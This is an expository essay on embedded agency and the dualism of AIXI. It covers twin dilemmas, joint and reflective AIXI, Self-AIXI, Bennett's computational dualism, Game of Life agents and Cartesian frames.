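An agent can stop cooperating with its twin if its hypotheses are too simple, as the friendly and hostile universes are. Suppose both twins cooperate once and one round remains. The first round raises the weight of the friendly universe to about 99%, which removes the reason to cooperate again. The twin will now cooperate with probability 0.90 if the agent cooperates and 0.82 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting about 4.3, so both twins defect. Neither universe describes players who make these calculations, so over a long game neither could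 be the true one. If each hypothesis instead gives both twins the same deterministic plan, whatever it is, the agent expects their actions to match in every round and continues to cooperate.

### Correlation and influence

Causal decision theorists object, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the agent can't change its twin's choice, even though that choice may resemble its own. In this framework, judging an action by what it causes means updating the weights of universes on percepts but not on the agent's own actions. In the original example, the twin then has a probability of 0.5 of cooperating whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

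*Universal AI as Imitation* calls it a characteristic error to learn from one's own actions as if they were evidence about which hypothesis is true. For example, a machine that has watched people carry umbrellas on rainy days can correctly infer rain when it sees an umbrella, but it shouldn't expect rain because it opened one itself.

The earlier example with echo and inverse has the same problem. The agent thought it would usually pick 1 in echo and 0 in inverse, so picking 0 seemed to be worth 0.875. But an agent that follows this reasoning picks 0 in both worlds, so its choice is no longer correlated with which world it is in. If the worlds are equally likely, it earns only 0.5 on average.

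An agent's choice stays correlated with its exact twin's even when the agent acts on that correlation. The twin reasons the same way and does the same, so both cooperate and get 3. This happens because they run the same program, and neither choice has to influence the other. This is the best reply to the objection, but it applies only as far as the two agents share their reasoning, and an agent that cooperates because it mistakes a habitual defector for its twin gets 0.

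*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for treating actions as evidence. Doing so makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason won't persuade causal theorists, who can agree that agents who cooperate with their twins earn more and still say that each would have earned 5 by defecting alone. The second is about convenience and doesn't show that the choice is rational. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if the calculation it shares with its twin had a different result. The researchers leave this theory aside because they find it hard to formalise in their setting.

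The behaviour doesn't strictly require an embedded agent. The researchers point out that a dualistic agent would behave identically if its only hypothesis were an environment with the same probabilities of percepts after each action. Such an agent would model its twin as usually copying its action, and so would treat a correlation as an influence.

The two sides have less to disagree about before the agent is copied. Suppose an agent knows that it will play against its copy and, like Orseau's copy-centred agent, values both futures equally. The average payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. The agent can cause both to cooperate by committing to cooperate before it is copied, because both inherit the commitment. After the copying, however, each cares only about its own payoff, and one that reasons causally would defect if it could. An agent that foresees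 this has a reason to make the commitment impossible to break.

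## Is dualism a fatal flaw of AIXI?

An agent has to change its own program to make a commitment it can't break, and AIXI has no action that does this. Soares illustrates this problem with a game in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. A robot with cargo worth $1 stands next to a second robot, Omega, with cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if the first robot has committed itself to dropping its cargo. Omega can't simulate a large program, so it checks whether the first eight registers (storage cells) of the robot's computer hold a simple program that drops the cargo on the next turn and then waits. The game lasts five steps and repeats many times, and the robot keeps its memory between rounds, so a learner has a chance to work out the rules.

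A short program written for this game gets the $100. AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, never does if it runs on the robot's computer and sends its actions to the output register. However long it trains, it can't choose the contents of the other registers, one of which holds its own program. The program's text affects the outcome, as in Tennenholtz's game with the disk space, but here the agent can't choose that text.

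One commenter on the post blamed the wiring, arguing that if no output makes a robot move right, no program can make it do so, however intelligent. Another proposed wiring AIXItl so that its actions are complete programs. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the chosen program and then reload the backup. This could satisfy Omega, whose check leaves the last of the eight registers free to run other code after the wait. Soares had warned that the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply if it can overwrite itself. The backup is meant to avoid this, but the commenter concedes that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and would not understand that it might die.

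The game therefore shows only that AIXItl fails when installed in one natural way. But the better wiring depends on a designer to move the boundary, because AIXItl can't move it itself.

### The charge

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which weighs programs by their length. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues more generally that this method can't serve as a foundation for artificial intelligence because of its dualism, not its incomputability. The post belongs to a series on "naturalized induction", or learning by an agent that can treat itself as part of nature.

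Each of AIXI's hypotheses treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment. No hypothesis describes a world that computes AIXI's choices the way a brain computes a person's, so AIXI cannot learn from any evidence that it is in such a world.

Bensinger lists three symptoms of AIXI's dualism. AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing actions whatever happens to its body ("immortalism"), it cares only about its own percepts ("preference solipsism"), and it has no reason to improve itself. The second comes from the reward more than from dualism. Hibbard's cleaning robot, for example, values a clean room instead of a percept, and a channel could still separate it from the room.

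Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI and its environment as made of different material. The environments in AIXI's class are computable and AIXI is not, so it consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it acts on. Computability is central to their account, whereas Bensinger treats it as secondary.

Whether dualism is a fatal flaw depends on what AIXI can learn about its hardware, whether it would protect that hardware, how much of the problem would remain if AIXI were computable, and what an ideal agent is for. People who seem to disagree about AIXI are often addressing different ones of these questions.

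### What AIXI can learn about its hardware

A commenter called Cyan objected to the claim that AIXI can't learn facts about itself that humans learn easily. AIXI's predictor can learn any computable pattern. If humans could learn something from observation that the predictor can't, human learning would seem to be incomputable, which Cyan found hard to believe.

AIXI's hypotheses include very detailed simulations. One might simulate a room with a robot, its camera and motors, and a computer that runs a close approximation of AIXI and gives off heat. If the simulated camera's signals keep matching AIXI's percepts, this hypothesis gains weight. AIXI can therefore learn that a robot exists, that its percepts come from the robot's camera, and that its actions move the robot's arm.

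Cyan later found a limit to this. To fit into AIXI's formula, the simulation has to take AIXI's action as an input and set the voltage on the robot's output wire to match. The simulated camera sends its signal to the simulated computer, but the computer's response doesn't determine that voltage. If a laser cuts the simulated computer in half, the next action still arrives from outside the simulation and the arm still moves.

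Another commenter, V_V, pointed out that the class also contains worlds in which AIXI's actions stop having any effect after a certain event, and some other device takes over the wire. So AIXI can represent the possibility that its actions will no longer matter if the laser cuts the computer. AlexMennen granted this but doubted that it would help much. The other device must be computable, so it can't be AIXI. The evidence that would favour such a hypothesis also arrives only after the event, when AIXI can no longer use it to decide.

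So Cyan was right that AIXI can learn a great deal about the machine, including that destroying it would cut AIXI off from the world. But AIXI can't learn that its choices come from the machine. This matters most when damage changes the agent's choices instead of blocking them, as the whisky does in the gridworld. AIXI would plan as if it would still choose perfectly while drunk, because its formula takes a maximum at each later step.

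### Magnets and anvils

Critics often illustrate the danger of dualism with an anvil that AIXI might drop on its own head to see what happens. Bensinger has an imaginary defender, Xia, propose that engineers put AIXI through many barely safe modifications, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that its right arm slows down. Xia argues that AIXI would eventually learn how its hardware affects its behaviour. The engineers could also reward it for upgrading itself.

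Whether AIXI can learn from a magnet's interference with its computer depends on what counts as its past action. Suppose the magnet makes the computer output "left" when AIXI's formula gives "right". If AIXI's history records the computer's output, it contains "left". AIXI takes past actions as given when it updates its hypotheses and doesn't check whether its formula would have chosen them. It therefore treats "left" as its own earlier decision, which is no evidence about the world.

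AIXI could instead use only its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen, much as Orseau and Ring's agent checks its memory. It would then find, for example, that it chose "right" but the arm moved left. AIXI can learn that a magnet near a fuse swaps its actions, because this is an ordinary hypothesis about an environment. The simplest explanation of many such incidents may be a short description of the computer's physics, which also predicts that a falling anvil would spoil every later action. AIXI would then avoid the anvil, although it would still treat its choices as coming from outside the environment.

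This defence works only if engineers can tamper with the computer without destroying anything, and if the physics that applies to magnets carries over to anvils. It also assumes that the computer calculates AIXI's choices almost perfectly when nobody interferes. A rough approximation would make its own mistakes, which might look like interference when the choices are later recalculated with more computing power.

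AIXI can also represent the end of its percepts, through the missing probability in its semimeasures. If rewards are never negative and the end counts as a reward of 0 forever, AIXI has a reason to avoid it. But it can learn about this danger only while it survives. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, one in which its percepts never stop and one in which they stop with probability 0.1 at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis drops to about 11%, because the chance of surviving that long under that hypothesis is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The weight drops this way even if the dangerous hypothesis is true and AIXI survived by luck.

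V_V attributed much of the problem to a general difficulty of learning. The usual guarantees require environments in which an agent can recover from any mistake, and an agent cannot recover from being crushed by an anvil. AlexMennen added that no agent does well in all environments that lack this property, since one may permanently penalize an action and another may permanently penalize not taking it. This part of the anvil problem would affect Emmy too.

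The remaining problem is specific to dualism. Soares argued that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the code that makes its predictions, because it assumes that it will go on acting like AIXItl. People who believed in immaterial souls still avoided cliffs, so a dualist can be careful. But people feel pain and fear heights before they have any theory of the mind, and Xia's training would have to supply a substitute for that pain and fear.

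### Joint AIXI

Critics have often asserted that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but when Cole Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof, he found none. He and Hutter investigated the claim in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They start with the most direct change to AIXI, letting its hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts, and call the result joint AIXI.

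Joint AIXI uses a universal mixture over whole histories. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives a probability to the complete sequence of actions and percepts, and the mixture is their weighted sum:

$$\xi_U(h) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h)$$

To predict the next percept, joint AIXI conditions on the history and on the action it is considering:

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_t a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h_t a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h_t a_t)}$$

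It then alternates sums and maximums like AIXI, but a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action well, as in the embedded Bayesian agent that plays against its twin.

For example, suppose one joint hypothesis pairs the echo environment with an agent that picks 1 with probability 0.9, and the other pairs the inverse environment with an agent that picks 1 with probability 0.1. Both start with a weight of ½. If the agent picks 1, the weight of echo becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and echo gives a reward of 1. If the agent picks 0, the weight of inverse becomes 0.9, and inverse gives a reward of 1. Joint AIXI therefore predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 whichever action it takes, while AIXI predicts it with probability ½.

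Exactly one of the two actions is rewarded in each environment, so the two probabilities of reward would add up to 1 if they described the same environment. Joint AIXI's add up to 1.8. This isn't a contradiction, because each probability is conditional on a different action, and joint AIXI treats its action as evidence about which environment it is in. But as before, an agent whose choice has no real correlation with the environment earns only ½ on average. The first reward corrects the error if these are the only two hypotheses, but the error may last with all the hypotheses of the universal mixture.

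### When an adversary picks the actions

AIXI isn't one of its own hypotheses, and joint AIXI may have the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks joint AIXI's actions. In the true environment, called echo, each reward repeats the action before it, so the predictor only has to learn that rule.

They prove that some sequences of actions prevent this. The probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct reward repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, then after 100 such shortfalls the mixture gives the whole series of correct rewards a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and this probability keeps falling towards 0. AIXI's mixture always gives the series at least the prior weight of echo. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore lacks the dominance on which AIXI's convergence theorem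 depends.

No program can produce such a sequence of actions. If one did, a joint hypothesis could pair that program with echo and predict the entire history, and the mixture would shift weight toward that hypothesis.

The positive theorem concerns a normalised version of the mixture, in which the probabilities of the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the mixture gives probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, and the remaining 0.3 is missing because some programs print nothing more. Normalisation raises the probability of a reward of 1 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictions converge to the correct percepts in every deterministic environment in the class, for any sequence of actions that keeps the exchange going.

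Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in echo. The normalised predictor learns echo even under the adversary's actions, so the wrong reward's probability must become negligible compared with the right one's. The lapses can therefore only come from the missing probability. Joint AIXI keeps giving some probability to receiving no further percept, because some of the programs that predicted the adversary's actions would stop there.

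Both theorems adapt earlier results about predicting selected bits of a sequence by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who wanted to learn labels when the labelled examples follow no learnable pattern. Assuming hostile actions is much harsher for an agent, since joint AIXI would choose its own actions. It may never choose the sequences that cause the failure, and nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that normalisation helps in the same way when the environment is random, but they leave the question open.

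They also mention a compromise that takes every joint hypothesis, keeps only its predictions of percepts, and updates its weight only on how well it predicted them. For echo and inverse, this gives ½ for both actions, as AIXI does. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's, so it retains AIXI's guarantee even though its hypotheses originally described the agent and world together.

These results don't settle whether dualism harms AIXI, because joint AIXI is a different agent. They do show that the obvious fix loses a guarantee and that a small technical change restores part of it.

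### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so none of those environments can contain it. A separate fix enlarges the class to include environments that can.

The repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. Each query specifies a program, possibly the one making the query, and a probability $p$. The oracle returns yes if the specified program outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may return a random answer.

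This freedom prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

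Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such oracles to build reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, and the agent itself can be written as such a program. It can therefore assign positive probability to a world containing another machine that runs the same calculation it does. The oracle also fills in the probability left missing by programs that never finish, and this gap was the reason joint AIXI lost its predictions.

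The agent's actions now come from a process within the class, so there is no reason to treat them as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter write that reflective AIXI neatly resolves the problems they found in joint AIXI, and they call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can make guesses about reflective AIXI's behaviour that eventually settle. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do this for exact AIXI.

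There are many reflective oracles, however, and none is singled out as the right one. Two agents with different oracles may break ties differently. Guesses that eventually settle may also take too long to be useful. An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from a faster processor, so Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat repeated self-improvement. Wyeth (2025) continued to study embedded agents with unlimited computation in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. Such an agent is only partly embedded by Demski and Garrabrant's list, because it isn't smaller than its world.

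### Predicting one's own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) defines another variant, Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI plans by searching through all its future choices, whereas Self-AIXI maximises only over its next action and predicts what it will do afterwards.

Suppose two steps remain in echo, and the agent expects to pick 1 at the last step with probability 0.7. Picking 1 now is worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, and picking 0 is worth 0.7, so the agent picks 1. AIXI values the same action at 2 because it assumes a perfect choice at the last step. Each good choice is also evidence that the agent follows a good policy, so its predictions of its own actions improve.

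This could help with some kinds of self-damage. A hypothesis about a policy is a function of the history, so it can include "moves at random after drinking whisky". A Self-AIXI that had learned this would value the whisky route as SARSA does, by the moves it will actually make. But it can learn such facts only from experiences it survives.

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing new about the world from its own choice and can't treat that choice as evidence about what a copy of itself will do. Wyeth and Hutter show that, under this independence assumption, its percept predictions are the same as those of AIXI's ordinary mixture, up to a constant factor. The theory also requires the class of policies to include an optimal one. Reflective oracles can provide such a class, but then the agent again has unlimited computing power.

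### Software, interpreter and reality

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, accuses AI research of a different dualism, in which software takes the place of the mind and hardware that of the body. If $f_1$ is a program, $f_2$ the interpreter that runs it and $f_3$ the world in which it pursues its goals, success depends on

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

It makes no sense, then, to call $f_1$ intelligent on its own, because the same program does different things under a different interpreter.

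As evidence, Bennett notes that AIXI's Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of universal machine, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

This supports a weaker conclusion than Bennett wants. The universal machine sets AIXI's prior, but it isn't the computer that runs AIXI, so replacing the universal machine can lower AIXI's score even if a perfect channel separates AIXI from the world. Thompson's chip, whose behaviour changed with its temperature, is better evidence for Bennett's point.

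Bennett's alternative starts with the world, defined as a set of possible states, rather than with an agent. A "program" is any set of states, and it counts as true when the present state belongs to it. A finite selection of programs, called a vocabulary, describes one part of the world, such as a particular computer. A task lists inputs and correct outputs in this vocabulary, and a policy is a statement that restricts the outputs. Thinking is then a change in the state of the world, and the theory does not need a boundary around the thinker.

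Bennett also drops the preference for short hypotheses and instead chooses the weakest policy that fits the known examples, meaning the one compatible with the largest number of possible statements. Writing a rule in a different language can change its length but not which cases it allows. Bennett proves that the weakest policy is the most likely to generalise if all tasks are equally probable, and reports experiments in which weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

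The number of cases still depends on the vocabulary, which determines which cases count as distinct. Bennett's upper limit on intelligence therefore requires the best vocabulary as well as the weakest policy, and Bennett acknowledges that finding that vocabulary would mean searching an infinite space. The assumption that all tasks are equally probable also serves some of the purpose that the simplicity prior serves in AIXI. Bennett defends it on the ground that the world does not favor any goal over another, but a designer usually cares about a few tasks much more than the rest. So this theory also describes an ideal that nobody can build, although its ideal has no channel between agent and environment.

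### What an ideal is for

One defence of AIXI is that, although nobody should expect to build it, it can serve as a yardstick, with real agents scored by how closely they approach an AIXI outside their world. Soares responds with a second game, in which a robot and Omega each get a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. If Omega cooperates, the robot can exploit it to get 3 and leave Omega with 0, but working out how to do this takes heavy computation. Omega can feel the robot's heat and defects whenever the robot warms up.

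A robot that stays cool and cooperates gets 2. AIXItl heats up no matter what it chooses, so it gets 1 even if it always cooperates. The Legg-Hutter measure can't capture this difference because it gives agents with the same policy the same score.

One commenter replied that humans can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Soares thought this didn't excuse an ideal, and he was right if the ideal is supposed to cover physical agents. But he still calls AIXI a useful and impressive model, and he doesn't condemn Solomonoff induction. He denies only that AI research amounts to finding better approximations of AIXI, and several of his critics in the discussion agreed with him on that point.

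On the evidence so far, dualism is a fatal flaw in AIXI as a complete theory of physical agents, because it leaves out effects like heat that can determine the outcome. AIXI still works as a theory of learning when the agent and environment affect each other only through actions and observations. The argument that AIXI would inevitably destroy itself is weaker than critics first suggested, since careful training might teach it to avoid damage, but nobody has tested this on anything close to AIXI.

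Giving up dualism also has a drawback, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent has access to its own program and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it proves that taking $5 leads to more money, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10.

Given a choice between $5 and $10, an agent that decides by searching for proofs about the results of its actions takes the $5 if it has enough time to search. Consider the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so the agent finds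 the proof and takes the $5. More thought doesn't help, since the proof contains no error. AIXI would take the $10 once it had learned the rules, because its hypotheses treat its action as an input and it never tries to prove which action it will choose.

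## An agent simulated inside the Game of Life: deriving the boundary

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start with a world that contains no agent and ask when part of that world behaves like an agent. Most of the models described so far start with an agent and add a world around it.

Their example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway published in 1970. It consists of an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each time step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a universal Turing machine out of cells, so Life can run any program, including a reinforcement learner.

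Lewandowski and colleagues call such a world a universal-local environment. It is universal because its ordinary dynamics can carry out any computation. It is local because the same rule applies everywhere and a cell's next state depends on only a few cells. They use Life to show that such environments exist, but they do not suggest programming an agent in it.

### Forty-four cells

To predict a single cell one tick ahead, we need to know the cell and its 8 neighbours. To predict a patch of 10 by 10 cells, we need the patch and the ring of cells around it. The patch and ring together form a square of 12 by 12, so the ring has 144 − 100 = 44 cells. Influence travels at most one cell per tick, so predicting further ahead requires a wider ring:

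| Ticks ahead | Cells around a single cell | Cells around a 10 by 10 patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 |
| 100 | 40,400 | 44,000 |

Once we pick a patch and a number of ticks, the world's rule determines the ring, so we don't have to list the channels through which the outside can affect the patch.

### When a patch faces a POMDP

Suppose the cells of a patch simulate a machine, and each step of the machine takes $k$ ticks. Let Θ be the cells that hold its internal state, $X$ the cells it reads as input and $Y$ the cells it uses for output. The input and the internal state together determine the next internal state and the output. Lewandowski and colleagues require that

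$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

where $b^k(\Theta)$ is the ring of cells that can affect the internal state within $k$ ticks. In other words, the machine's input must include everything that can reach it.

They prove that if this condition holds, the machine is a policy with a memory and its environment is a POMDP. The state of the POMDP is the whole grid, the observation is the content of the input cells, and the action is the content of the output cells. The result follows because the world's rule determines what the machine does next from its internal state and the ring, which is the input. The standard formalism is therefore a special case, although the input doesn't have to include a reward.

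In the simplest case, $k$ is 1 and the input is the ring of 44 cells. We can take the 36 cells along the patch's edge as the output, because they are the only cells in the patch that touch the ring. The ring and the edge update at the same tick, so the ring responds to the edge as it was one tick earlier. This resembles Ramstedt and Pal's real-time interaction more than a turn-based game.

The condition is hard to meet. It fails if a machine reads input only on its left side but can be hit from the right by a glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Thompson's evolved circuit had the same problem with heat, which affected the circuit although nobody had listed it as an input. In Life, we can solve the problem by counting the whole ring as input. The ring has 2⁴⁴ possible contents, about 18 trillion, so the set of percepts is finite, as Leike's proof requires.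 But if each step of the machine takes 100 ticks, its percept has to include 4,400 cell states, 44 for each tick.

The theorem also represents damage in an unusual way. If a glider wrecks the machine, the formalism treats the glider as one more percept and the wreckage as the machine's new internal state. The patch still has a policy, which is now whatever the debris does. The patch is formally still an Alexei because the rule of Life never changes, but the world can change everything we would ordinarily call its program.

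The theorem also applies to a fixed set of cells. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so it can cross a 10 by 10 patch in about 40 ticks. If an agent moved like this, the theorem would still apply to the cells the agent had left behind.

### A limit that nobody imposes

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted to formalise the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much bigger than an agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Researchers usually limit the agent by hand, for example by restricting how much it can store. An embedded agent is limited anyway, because it occupies a finite patch of an infinite grid, and any finite patch has a finite number of possible states. A patch of 100 cells, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰.

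If its input never changes, a machine with $n$ states must return to an earlier state within $n$ steps and then repeat itself. For example, it can't produce 1s forever with ever longer gaps between them, because counting the gaps would eventually take more than $n$ states. So no patch, however large, can produce every behaviour.

This limit applies to the patch on its own. The head of a Turing machine also has only a finite number of states, but it can carry out any computation because it reads and writes a tape outside itself. Peshkin's cart needed no memory of its own once it could set an external bit. A patch that can write to its surroundings and read them back can therefore do more than its size alone would allow.

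Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further limits. A machine has a minimum size, which prevents it from reading or writing arbitrarily small details of its world. And if one of the machine's steps takes many ticks, it can't follow events as fast as they happen.

### Complex but predictable

They then propose an objective for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it is given $y$. The agent's interactivity is

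$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

where behaviour consists of inputs and outputs. An agent whose inputs and outputs are always 0 has a very simple future, so both terms are small. If the next 1,000 bits of its behaviour are coin flips, both terms are about 1,000, and the difference is again close to zero. Interactivity is high only if the future is complex by itself but easy to describe once we know the past.

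Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity. A description of a machine is enough to reproduce its behaviour, so that behaviour can't be much more complex than the machine. This gives an upper limit. For a lower limit, they describe a machine that uses part of its capacity to store its history and another part to simulate a smaller machine. It searches through possible futures for one that is complex but predictable from the stored history.

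The argument for the upper limit has a weakness, because it treats all of the behaviour as the machine's own product even though the inputs come from the world. Suppose the world sends a tiny patch the same million random bits over and over. The patch's future is then both complex and predictable from its past, so its interactivity is about a million bits, however small the patch is. The argument is more convincing if the agent receives only its own outputs.

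Interactivity is also a doubtful measure of adaptation. A machine that stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them in a loop has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits, but it doesn't adapt to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues propose only as a "thesis", which they call speculative, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so their learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. Its interactivity is the total squared error the predictor would make if it stopped learning, minus the total if it continues. If the squared errors over the next three steps would be 4, 4 and 4 for the frozen predictor, and 4, 2 and 1 for the learning one, the interactivity is 12 − 7 = 5. If the predictor stops learning, the two totals are equal and the interactivity is 0. If the policy stops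 changing, the predictor can eventually learn it completely, and the interactivity then falls to 0 as well. To keep its interactivity above 0, the agent has to keep finding behaviour that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict.

The experiments had no external environment. Each agent observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Its predictor was linear, meaning it computed weighted sums. The researchers compared two policy networks with several layers, one also linear and the other a ReLU network, which sets negative numbers to zero between layers.

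The linear network sustained its interactivity, while the ReLU network's collapsed. The linear network's actions formed a wave that kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could follow it for a short time, but only a learning one could do so throughout. The ReLU network's actions had no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network increased its interactivity a lot, and widening its layers increased it slightly.

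A linear predictor may suit a linear policy better, so the comparison doesn't show that linear networks adapt better in general. It also reveals little about embedded agents, because none of these networks ran inside a universal-local environment.

### Every patch has a boundary

The ring around a patch doesn't depend on what the patch contains. A blank patch of 10 by 10 cells has a ring of 44 cells, and so does a patch of the same size that simulates a learner. If we move the patch one column to the right, we get a new patch that shares 90 cells with the old one and has its own ring. A "block" of four live cells, which never changes unless something disturbs it, has a ring of 12. We can also describe the blank patch as a machine whose surroundings are a POMDP. The theorem therefore determines where a given patch ends but can't identify which patches are agents, so it is compatible with Abel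 and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a choice of frame.

A related proposal identifies the boundary of a living thing with its Markov blanket, a statistical term for a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the values of those variables, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others divide an organism's blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. The ring in Life is similar, but it isn't always a Markov blanket. Suppose a collision sent one glider into the patch and another far away, and the ring is now blank. If we find the first glider, we can still infer that the second exists. The ring limits what can affect the patch next, but it doesn't remove correlations that come from a shared past. Critics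 such as the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg also object that a blanket belongs to a statistical model, so finding one doesn't prove that the system has a corresponding physical boundary. Even a real blanket wouldn't be enough to identify an agent, since we can also model a stone as having one.

### Choosing only the first pattern

Orseau and Ring also use Life to illustrate their space-time embedding, in which the agent is only bits on the world's tape. A designer fills a square of cells with an initial pattern, and the rule of the world does everything else. If $\pi_1$ is the initial pattern, $\pi_{1:t}$ the series of patterns up to tick $t$, and $l$ the number of bits the designer may use, the best agent is

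$$\pi_1^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})\ \middle|\ \pi_1\right]$$

Here $u$ is the utility at each tick and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that tick. This formula has a single maximum, over the initial pattern, whereas AIXI's has one for every step. It contains no actions or percepts. As with bounded optimality, the designer makes the only choice, but here the designer is also part of the world. The formula doesn't need a separate limit on computing time, because the world computes the agent and a pattern that works too slowly gets less done.

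In their example, the utility is 1 at every tick as long as a certain pattern inside the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders arriving from outside can destroy it. The best initial pattern keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. If the square is large enough, this pattern may learn about its surroundings and avoid the gliders. The utility function doesn't have to be written anywhere inside the agent.

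Orseau and Ring point out that the boundary may blur or disappear after the first tick. The agent may drift away from its original cells and take its heart with it. If the utility were instead the number of live cells in the entire grid, no particular patch would have to remain the agent. They treat where the boundary lies, and what it means for an agent to die, as questions their framework lets people ask.

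The heart example supports Wyeth and Hutter's complaint, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that this model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. If the gliders never reach one corner of the square, a motionless heart in that corner ranks as high as one with the cleverest defence. The formula ranks patterns by their results but doesn't explain how they achieve them. Orseau and Ring admit that their framework may be a step backward for narrow AI, because hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does. They also say that we know far too little about the dynamics of our own universe to solve the equation.

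### Rain, sun and an umbrella

We can write the designer's problem as a table. Each row is a possible initial pattern of the square, each column is a possible initial pattern of everything else, and each entry is the resulting history of the grid. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) study such tables in *Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to every pair. The same possible worlds can appear in many frames, and each frame divides them differently into agent and environment.

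The slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) give a small example:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

An agent can ensure a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column. It controls the fact if it can both ensure and prevent it. In this table, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, but not the weather.

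An agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact, which means that for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. The agent in the table can't observe the weather because it has no row for "umbrella only if it rains". If it finds out the weather before it chooses, it gains this row and another for "umbrella only if it is sunny". It can then observe the weather and also control whether its choice suits the weather. The agent's inputs and outputs therefore follow from the table, whereas the designer of a reinforcement learner has to specify them first.

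Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. Every row has the same entry in this column. The agent can still observe the weather, but it no longer controls anything, because it can't ensure that it carries an umbrella in a world where it doesn't exist.

Frames can also represent commitments. If the agent commits to carrying an umbrella, it loses the rows for its other options, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent with fewer options as a subagent of its earlier self. AIXI could not make such a commitment in Soares's game with the cargo, because none of its actions could remove its later options.

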